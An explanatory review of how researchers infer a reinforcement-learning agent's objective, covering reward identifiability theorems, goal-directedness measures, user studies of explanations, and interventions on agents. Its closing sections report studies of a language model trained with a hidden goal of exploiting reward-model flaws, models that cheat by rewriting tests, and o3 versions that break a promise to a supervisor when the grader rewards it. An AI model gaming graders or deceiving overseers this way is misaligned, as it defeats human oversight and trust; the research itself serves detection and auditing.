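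The policy stays the same because the potentials cancel. The agent gains a state's discounted potential when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole game, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot change where it started. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can make the best policy no longer optimal in some environment.

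Watching the agent learn may not reveal its objective either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Q-values based on the potentials. The two make the same updates throughout training, and for a broad class of policies their behavior is indistinguishable. Someone who watched the whole training run could not tell whether the designers had rewarded the middle square or started the agent with a high estimate of that square's value.

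### What a second environment adds

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much one environment leaves open. Their agents receive a bonus for acting randomly, with weight λ, so they take every action sometimes and better actions more often. Suppose an observer knows the rules of the environment, γ, λ and the probability of every action in every state. The observer can still choose any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward will then fit:

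f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 1,000 states and four actions, the reward consists of 4,000 numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only three independent numbers per state, or 3,000 in all. This leaves one number per state undetermined. An action can be attractive because of its immediate reward or because of the states it leads to, and the agent's choices reflect only the sum of the two.

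A second discount factor can separate the coin reward from the shaped reward. With γ = 0.5 and the rewards in the table unchanged, the coin reward favors "right" on A by 2.5, while the shaped reward favors it by 4.5. An agent that makes mistakes would therefore make fewer of them on A under the shaped reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two agents with the same reward but different discount factors, or different rules of movement, are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The same calculation also shows when no reward fits both agents.

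The two environments must differ in a way that lets the observer rule out other rewards. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the observer cannot rule out a new reward if one potential in the first environment and another in the second each turn the original reward into that new one. Cao and colleagues add that errors in the measured probabilities can have a large effect when the environments provide nearly the same information.

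An experimenter who can choose the agent's environments can learn more about its reward, and Amin, Jiang and Singh took this approach in 2017. According to Cao and colleagues, watching an agent in several suitably chosen environments can identify a reward that depends only on the state, except for its scale and an added constant. The scale stays unknown because an agent that always takes the best action would make the same choices if all its rewards doubled.

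These theorems are hard to apply to a trained network because they assume that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so, in each environment. A network with fixed parameters does not work out a new best policy when the rules change, so odd behavior may be a failure to adapt. Engineers could retrain it under the new rules, but the retrained agent might learn a different objective, and the theorem for two agents requires both to have the same objective.

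### When the observer's assumptions are slightly wrong

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) compares different kinds of evidence by the rewards that each leaves possible. A perfect agent reveals less about its reward than a noisy one, because its choices show only which action is best, while a noisy agent's mistakes also show how much better that action is than the others.

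Skalse and colleagues also identified an ambiguity that arises when an action's outcome is random. For example, a lever might open the left or the right door with equal probability. The reward could be 10 behind the left door and 0 behind the right, the reverse, or 5 behind each. Pulling the lever is worth 5 on average in every case, so the agent behaves the same way. If an engineer then makes the lever always open the left door, pulling it is worth 10, 0 or 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes have changed, a reward inferred under the old probabilities may be wrong by any amount. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the state the agent arrives in, as they do here.

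The observer's model of the agent can also be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three standard models: an agent that always acts optimally, an agent that makes mistakes more often when they lose it less reward, and an agent that gets a bonus for acting randomly. The optimal model is not robust to any error. The other two are robust to a wrong guess about how random the agent is, but none of the three is robust to even a tiny error in the discount factor or the rules of the environment.

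A tiny error in the discount factor can matter so much because of shaping. Suppose the agent's true discount factor is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.91. The observer will accept any reward that differs from the true one by shaping with γ = 0.91. If some state has a potential of 1,000, the mismatch adds a false reward of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for entering that state, as much as the coin is worth. Potentials can be arbitrarily large, so the false reward can be too.

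This is a worst case, and an algorithm that favors small, simple rewards would be unlikely to choose such a potential. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments from 2021 in which better models of the agent reduced the error in the inferred reward. Engineers who trained an agent themselves know its discount factor and usually have the simulator, so they are better placed than psychologists studying people. An outsider might not have this advantage, because it is often hard to establish afterward which discount factor produced a policy.

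### Goals or errors?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who does not know how an agent turns rewards into actions. They focus on people, who make systematic errors, but their argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent as a reward and a planner, the procedure that produces a policy from the reward, whether well or badly. The observer sees only the policy.

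Any reward fits any policy if the planner is strange enough. For example, a planner could ignore its reward and always produce the observed policy. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible pair also leaves the policy unchanged. A competent CoinRun agent that seeks the coin acts exactly like an agent whose goal is to avoid the coin but which always picks the worst action for that goal. Testing the agent in more environments can't distinguish the two pairs, because they predict the same behavior everywhere.

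The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they argue that this fails too:

1. A short extra program can run any planner on its reward and so produce the policy. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code can turn the policy into one of the absurd pairs, such as a reward of 0 with a planner that always produces this policy. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
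3. Reversing a pair takes little more than two minus signs, so the reversed version is about as simple as the original.
4. A sensible pair has to specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. The policy doesn't contain that information, so the sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones.

The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to the detail needed to describe human biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate or wine.

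They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. People share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about what someone else wants. The usual interpretation of CoinRun, for example, assumes that an agent that can jump over obstacles and dodge monsters could also pick up a coin if that were its goal, so researchers treat running past the coin as a sign of a different goal.

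Another reply is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tried this in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties.

The argument is weaker when the observer has more than behavior to go on. In a chess program that searches ahead, the planner and the rule for scoring positions may be separate pieces of code, and an engineer can read both. A trained network has no parts labeled this way, but its engineers know that the training algorithm reinforced actions that earned more reward. It is therefore very implausible that the agent consistently defeats its own purposes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds, because this evidence comes from the training process and not from the policy.

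### Ambiguous rewards and unknown policies

Most of these results assume the observer knows the complete policy, including what the agent would do in states it never reaches. In practice, observers have only recordings of the states it did reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that, for agents with a bonus for randomness, recordings determine the reward except for shaping and arbitrary changes in states the agent never visits. Skalse and colleagues found something similar for optimal agents. Rewards in unvisited states are almost unconstrained, as long as they aren't high enough that the agent should have gone there.

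CoinRun illustrates how recorded behavior lacks information about states the agent never visited. A complete list of what the coin-seeker and the wall-seeker do in every state would show that they treat a misplaced coin differently, but recordings of ordinary levels contain no misplaced coins.

In the three-square corridor, the reward remains ambiguous even when the policy is fully known. Every candidate reward predicts the same actions, so choosing the wrong one does no harm until something changes, such as the rules or the discount factor. Shaping is often harmless even when the rules change. If the designers attach the reward to events, such as entering square B, the shaped reward leads to the same best policy under any rules of movement, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

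Not knowing the agent's policy is more dangerous because the candidate objectives imply different behavior in situations that may well occur. The remedy is to test the agent in more situations, but each test covers only some of those that could arise.

### Rewards implied by Q-values

Access to the agent's Q-values removes some of the ambiguity. Subtracting the discounted value of the best next action from a Q-value leaves the immediate reward:

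R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the states s′ that may follow, and the value after the game ends is 0. In the three-square corridor, the Q-values for the coin reward give 10 − 0 = 10 for stepping right from B and 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for stepping right from A. The Q-values for the shaped reward give 0 − 0 = 0 and 9 − 0.9 × 0 = 9 for the same two steps. The calculation recovers both rewards, although the policies are identical.

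Skalse and colleagues prove in general that an exact table of Q-values determines the average reward for every action in every state, so shaping no longer causes ambiguity. The lever example remains ambiguous because only the average over the two doors enters the Q-value. This result doesn't conflict with the proof by Yau and colleagues, which concerns what Q-values do not determine about the path an agent expects to take.

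The formula also produces an answer when the Q-values are wrong because, as Skalse and Abate note, any Q-function corresponds to some reward. The calculation therefore never fails in a way that would reveal the error. It is also sensitive to small errors because it takes the difference between two large estimates. If a network estimated both the value of stepping right from A and the best value on B as 9.5, each estimate would be only about 5% off, but the implied reward for that step would be 9.5 − 0.9 × 9.5 = 0.95 when the actual reward is zero.

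Training pushes a Q-network toward satisfying the Bellman equation in the states the agent visits. In other states, the estimates depend on how the network generalizes, and training does not force the value of one state to agree with the value of the next. The memorizing Amidar agent consistently overestimated future reward on unfamiliar boards, so rewards calculated from its estimates there would have largely reflected those errors.

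The method therefore offers little help where people need it most. In ordinary CoinRun levels, accurate Q-values would imply a reward at the end of the level for both the coin-seeker and the wall-seeker. The designers already know about this reward because they supplied it. In levels where the coin has been moved, the two agents' Q-values could differ, but those levels are outside the training data.

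The implied rewards may still suggest what to test. If they were consistently high at end walls without coins and close to 0 elsewhere, a researcher would have good reason to suspect that the agent sought the wall. Rewards scattered over unrelated states would suggest that the network had no coherent estimate there.

Cao and colleagues' formula can compute a reward from a PPO agent's policy and its critic's values, but only if the policy is optimal for those values. The CoinRun agent does not meet that condition, because its policy was inconsistent with its critic's values at the end wall.

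### Does the agent have an objective at all?

An inferred reward does not show that the agent has a goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that, when the model of the agent includes a bonus for randomness, for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability there is a reward that explains it. This includes the policy of an agent that wanders aimlessly.

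MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, therefore ask how much a goal helps to predict what an agent does. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting it. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it for a known goal, a researcher proceeds as follows:

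1. Write the goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome.
2. For each level of success at that goal, find the policy that reaches this level while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. This covers poor players as well as perfect ones.
3. Find the policy in this collection that best predicts the agent's actions.
4. Measure how much better it predicts them than a uniform random guess.

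In symbols, for an agent that chooses among k actions at each step,

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[Σ_t (log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/k))]

The number β sets how strongly the predicting policy π_β favors actions that serve the goal.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing averages −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The score measures how well the cheese explains the behavior, so a researcher has to check separately whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

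If the goal is unknown, the researcher can search over many utility functions, for example with a neural network that assigns a utility to each state. MacDermott and colleagues computed one score for the official reward and another for an unknown goal in a small grid world with a goal area and a cliff. Both scores fell toward 0 as they made the agent's actions more random. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four, the score for the official reward fell because more policies could do well by accident. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicted this better than the official reward did.

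Such a search can therefore find a goal that describes the agent better than its training reward. But it uses only behavior from the environment where the researcher measures it. In ordinary CoinRun levels, "take the coin" and "reach the wall" predict the same actions and would receive the same score. The memorizing Amidar agent would probably also score well on the normal board, where its actions earned many points. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might still predict an agent's behavior after the environment changes, while spurious goals would not, but they leave that test to future work.

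The score also depends on which variables the researcher includes. If they omit what the agent is pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low. If they include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a score as evidence from a particular set of variables and don't take a low score as proof that the agent has no goal.

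*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, concluding that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively." It finds problems both with judging goals from behavior and with looking for them inside a network. Somebody does have to choose the description of the world in which to look for goals. But once a researcher has fixed the variables and the environment, others can repeat the calculation and check its predictions. That is enough to compare "coin" with "wall", provided both are on the list of candidate goals and some levels separate the coin from the wall.

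*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a later test protocol, FIT-Eval by Chiappetta and Mahari, which checks whether a system's goal survives ambiguous instructions and attempts to divert it. The protocol draws on American case law about intent. Its scale for purpose starts with systems that only react, followed by systems that can restate a goal but are easy to redirect, and then systems that maintain a goal within a single context. A wall-seeking agent could be very hard to divert, so a stable goal isn't necessarily the intended one.

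*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses two of MEG's limits. It tests language-model agents in deliberately altered environments and in tasks with several goals, and examines what their internal representations contain. MacDermott and colleagues had similarly proposed extending MEG with utility functions that take a network's internal activity as input. This could uncover a goal that nobody had thought to list as a variable, but a researcher would still have to work out what that activity represented.

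## Experiments in which the agent's goal was known

To find out whether an explanation reveals an agent's objective, researchers need agents whose objectives they already know. They usually train several agents in the same game with different rewards. Participants then see explanations of each agent and say what it is trying to do, and the researchers check the answers against the rewards.

Experiments in which the agent's goal was known are uncommon. Towers and colleagues note that only 16 of the 74 papers surveyed by Milani and colleagues included a user study, and that most evaluations ask people to predict the agent's next action.

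The training reward is also an imperfect standard for checking answers about an agent's goal, because the agent may learn to pursue something else. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (*Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, 2021) acknowledge that nobody can yet obtain the ground truth about an agent's reasoning, and they use the rewards as an approximation. This is fairly safe when the agents visibly play differently, but those visible differences make the task easier than the two-agent test, where both agents play alike.

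### Clips with saliency maps

Huber and colleagues trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One received the game's normal rewards, another received rewards only for power pills, and the third received the normal rewards plus a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it. The researchers showed 133 people five short clips of each agent. Some participants saw clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had picked as important and varied, and others saw randomly chosen clips. Half of the groups also saw saliency maps, shown as green highlighting on the video.

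Participants chose up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, from a list of six: Pac-Man, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They gained points for right choices and lost points for wrong ones. The average totals were:

| Clips | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 2.55 |

Well-chosen clips raised the score significantly, with or without the maps. The maps did not help, and participants who saw the maps with random clips scored lower than those who saw random clips alone.

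Participants also described each agent's strategy in their own words, and the maps may have helped a little with this. Among people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, descriptions scored 2.13 on average with maps and 1.50 without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). The gain came mainly from participants noticing that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man, whereas the clips helped people recognize what the agents were pursuing.

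Huber and colleagues suggest that an agent may not attend to the objects it pursues in the way a person would. If so, an accurate map of the agent that was rewarded for power pills might not highlight them. Participants may also have ignored the maps, since fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers mentioned the highlighting. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what was important.

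### Clips with reward bars

Septon and colleagues ran similar studies with reward bars instead of saliency maps. In a driving simulation, they trained four agents with different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. One agent, "Fast and Furious", earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. In Ms. Pac-Man, they trained three agents to prefer normal pills, power pills or blue ghosts.

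The analysis covered 127 participants for the driving agents and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. Some saw video clips, and others saw still images with reward bars. Both formats showed moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random.

Participants with reward bars were significantly more accurate in both games. HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only for people who had no bars. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall.

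This is the best result for any explanation method in these studies, but the bars were labeled with the same reward types that participants had to rank, so people could read much of the answer from the chart. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to the task.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers could not read an agent's preferences from its rewards. The maze contains so many normal pills that an agent with the standard rewards concentrates on them, although each one is worth less than anything else it can eat. The researchers therefore watched each agent's actions and Q-values over several games to decide what it preferred, so the correct answers depended partly on the values shown in the bars. The driving study is stronger evidence because its rewards determined the correct order.

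The agents had also learned their separate values with HRA, so the bars could show an agent's preferences in the right order but still give a wrong prediction of what it would collect, as in Cliffworld.

Participants still had trouble telling which of two things an agent preferred when the preferences were close. When asked whether "Fast and Furious" preferred speed or changing lanes, 55% of participants who saw bars with HIGHLIGHTS answered correctly, compared with 44% of those who saw bars with random clips. Without bars, 26% answered correctly with HIGHLIGHTS and 18% with random clips. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. At most 31% of any group recognized that the blue-ghost agent preferred blue ghosts to normal pills.

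### Counterfactual images

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested counterfactual explanations. Each explanation is an altered game frame, for example one with a ghost removed, in which the agent would choose a different action.

To produce these images, the software records many frames and sorts them by the action the agent chose. It then trains a generative network to turn a frame from one group into one that could belong to another, changing as little as possible. The method needs only the agent's choices, so it works on any trained agent that plays from images.

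The study used three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One had the normal rewards and concentrated on blue ghosts, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one earned a small reward for every step it survived. Participants saw five important frames for each agent and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point only if they picked the right object and no wrong one. Picking Pac-Man did not affect the score.

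| What participants saw | Participants | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and actions only | 30 | 0.80 |
| Images from an older counterfactual method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Images from GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

Someone who picked one of the other five objects at random for each agent would average 0.6, so people who saw only frames and actions did little better than guessing. People did significantly better with the new images than with either alternative.

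There are two reasons for caution. In a separate test, the same agents took the intended action in only 46% to 59% of the altered frames, which means that many of these images misrepresent the agent's behavior. The researchers also recruited 30 people for each group but excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactual images, which could not apply to people who had none, so the remaining GANterfactual-RL participants may simply have been more attentive.

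The better understanding did not help participants choose which agent to use for scoring points or for surviving a long time. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. An agent that takes risks to hunt blue ghosts can score more than one that lives longer, though people often assume the opposite.

In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) separated predicting an agent's actions from understanding its preferences. Their method looks for alternative situations that the agent could easily reach from its current one. They compared it with GANterfactual-RL in a small grid game where an agent must get a clear shot at a dragon. One agent kept its penalties low by walking around walls, and the other finished quickly by chopping through them.

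After seeing explanations, 121 participants predicted what the agents would do in new states. Those shown RACCER's explanations were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those shown GANterfactual-RL's, a significant difference. All participants then chose which of the two agents they would use to save costs and which to save time. The RACCER group chose correctly 53% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 59%, while guessing between the two agents would give 50%.

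So an explanation can make people better at predicting actions without making them better at recognizing what an agent prefers. This is a problem for the many evaluations that measure only prediction.

### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

In 2025, Towers and colleagues asked participants directly which goal an agent was pursuing. They trained a separate Deep Q-Network in Ms. Pac-Man for each of four goals:

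- **Eat dots:** 1 point for every dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for every energy pill and every blue ghost.
- **Survive:** 0.5 points for every time step without losing a life.
- **Lose a life:** minus 0.5 points for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The last goal makes no sense to a human player. The researchers included it because someone debugging an agent needs to recognize irrational behavior too.

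The participants were 100 people recruited online in North America and the UK. Each question showed a moment in the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and participants picked one of the four goals and rated their confidence. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct | Share of answers given confidently | Correct when confident |
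|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past clip | A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Predicted reward timeline | A chart and text giving the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Action description | A sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | An image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

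The last two columns combine the answers that participants marked "confident" and "very confident". The saliency maps came from SARFA, the method by Puri and colleagues, and the reward timelines from temporal reward decomposition.

With 400 answers, guessing would usually be right between about 21% and 29% of the time. Accuracy with the action descriptions and with the saliency maps falls within that range. Only the past clips beat guessing for all four goals.

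#### Which goals people confused

Even the clips led to systematic mistakes. Participants recognized the agent that hunted energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the dot-eating agent only 40.5% of the time. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the pill-and-ghost hunter slightly more often than they identified it correctly. An agent clearing the maze of dots also eats the energy pills in its way, so a short clip may not show whether its goal was the dots or the pills.

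For the agent that was trying to die, 45 of 100 answers were correct. Another 28 said it was after pills and ghosts, and 21 said it was trying to survive, which is the opposite of its goal.

With the reward timelines, participants recognized the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% on the other three goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so anyone who noticed the minus signs could identify it without understanding the rest of the chart. To tell the others apart, participants had to work out which goal would produce rewards of a given size and frequency.

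With action descriptions, participants recognized the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. This is probably partly because they tended to guess "survive", which they answered 144 times although it was correct for only 100 questions. Giving that many "survive" answers without regard to the agent would have made them right about the surviving agent 36% of the time. They answered "lose a life" 86 times and "energy pills and ghosts" only 59 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots, and they call for more research on this.

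The saliency maps misled people in a more consistent way. For all four goals, the most common answer was wrong:

| Actual goal | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | Survive |
| Survive | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Lose a life | Eat dots |

According to Towers and colleagues, this happens because viewers ask which goal would make a person look at the highlighted objects, but a network with a different goal may depend on the same objects.

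#### Confidence and accuracy

Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign that they were right. With the clips, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With action descriptions, "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time, compared with 29% for "unconfident" ones. Some of these groups were small.

Ratings of the explanations were just as unreliable. Participants rated how well each kind of explanation helped them understand the agent's goal, on a scale from 1 to 5. Clips averaged 3.56 and action descriptions 3.50, although people with clips were nearly twice as accurate. A sentence such as "the agent moves left" is easy to understand, and participants may have mistaken understanding the sentence for understanding the agent. Time spent on the whole survey was only weakly correlated with accuracy (r = 0.325).

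Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses of their study. Some participants found the explanations or the task confusing, and the study had only four questions per explanation and no attention checks after the introduction. The agents also made occasional mistakes, which could have made their goals harder to recognize.

The most successful explanation was a recording of the agent's behavior at a similar moment in training. No group simply watched the agents play, so the results can't show whether such a recording works better than an ordinary clip. They do suggest that people learn more about an agent's goal from watching it act for several seconds than from analyzing a single action.

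Participants also chose from a list of four goals that always included the right one, so they could succeed by ruling out the other three and never had to think of a goal that wasn't listed. If researchers had run this survey on the CoinRun agent before anyone moved the coin, the list would have included "get the coin" but probably not "reach the end of the level". Most people would have chosen the coin, and the researchers would have marked them correct because the agent had been rewarded for getting it.

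### Editing a maze-solving agent

Other researchers have tested suspected objectives by intervening in the environment or the agent. An early example, from 2023, used an agent that the team that ran the CoinRun experiments had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner.

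In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) placed the cheese in different parts of about 5,000 mazes and examined which way the agent went at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Three distance measurements, including how far the cheese was from that square, predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for path length. This suggests that the agent had two goals, and that seeing the cheese nearby helped to activate one of them.

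The researchers then looked inside the network. About halfway through, it represents the maze as 128 grids of numbers, called channels. By eye, they found 11 channels whose high values followed the cheese around the maze. To check that the network used these channels to locate the cheese, they ran it on one maze but replaced the 11 channels with those from another:

- If the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the agent's most likely action changed in 40% of 200 mazes.
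- If the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in only 11%.

The second figure controls for the disruption that any replacement might cause. The channels therefore affected the agent mainly, but not exclusively, through the position of the cheese.

Mini and colleagues could also steer the agent by raising one number out of 32,768, which often sent it past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. The steps leading to each target square had an average probability of 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese steered the agent more effectively, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. No method could send the agent to every square, and targets far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach.

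This kind of edit has an advantage over moving the cheese because it can set two goals against each other without changing the maze. But the researchers found the 11 channels by looking for the cheese, which they already knew about. Those channels correspond to the goal the designers intended, and the researchers did not find a similar set for the corner.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

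In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a goal without being told what to look for. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training.

To give the model this objective, the researchers first trained it on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim as well as specific exploits.

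Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that found it had access to the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. The successful teams searched the data, tried to provoke behavior that would reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret.

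This is the only one of these experiments in which the people looking for the goal had no list of candidates. One comparison among four teams can't show how much each kind of access contributed. The teams also knew there was something to find. The training data contained documents that described the relevant flaws in plain English, and there would be no such documents for an objective that arose by accident.

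### Setting two beliefs against each other

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by researchers at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, uses similar invented documents to make a model believe that the program grading its work rewards the opposite of what another party wants.

For each comparison, the researchers train two copies of a model. One copy reads that the grader prefers a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy reads the reverse. Both then do ordinary programming tasks, and the researchers calculate

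gap = (rate of the style when the grader wants it) − (rate of the style when users want it)

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap. If the model's beliefs about the two parties don't affect its code, the gap is close to 0. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show a model obeying either one, so the copies can't learn which party to follow by imitation.

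An earlier version of the test failed because it gave the model a new belief about only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Its behavior changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the researchers could identify its actual target only after they set two parties in direct conflict.

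The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. The grader-pleasing version, for example, favored the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers think its training was at fault, because the original model had favored the grader and this version had learned its new target least well. Their explanation is plausible, but it also shows that an experimenter can't be sure that training has planted the intended goal.

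A second check used models from another organization, Redwood Research, that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by rewriting the tests. Learning to cheat raised the average gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that Kimi learned reward-seeking less readily.

The researchers then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, where nobody had planted a goal. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty. With the preferences reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were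 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought the grader would reward.

The test can compare only the parties that the researchers name, and could miss a stronger influence. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked, so a gap of 0 in a new model might mean only that the model had not adopted the new beliefs. Training on the documents could change the model in other ways, and a more capable model might recognize that someone had altered its beliefs.

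### What the successful tests had in common

The maze and contrastive-belief experiments both created situations in which the candidate objectives would lead to different actions. In the user studies, people mostly saw explanations of ordinary play, and their success depended on how different the agents already looked. Counterfactual images are closer to an intervention because they show a changed situation, but the software selects changes that alter the agent's next action, and those changes may not help distinguish between two goals.

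Both experiments relied on access that an ordinary user would not have. The maze researchers could read and edit the network's internal activity, and the contrastive-belief test requires retraining the model. In the audit, investigators used parameters and training data instead of a list of candidate goals.

Training data would be less revealing for CoinRun, because it consists of thousands of images in which a coin and a wall appear together, with no text saying that the agent might head for the wall. An investigator could search the images for everything that regularly accompanied the reward, which would include the end wall, the right-hand edge of the level and perhaps the shape of the last platform. The search would turn up candidate goals that nobody had suspected, but someone would still have to build levels in which these features appear separately.
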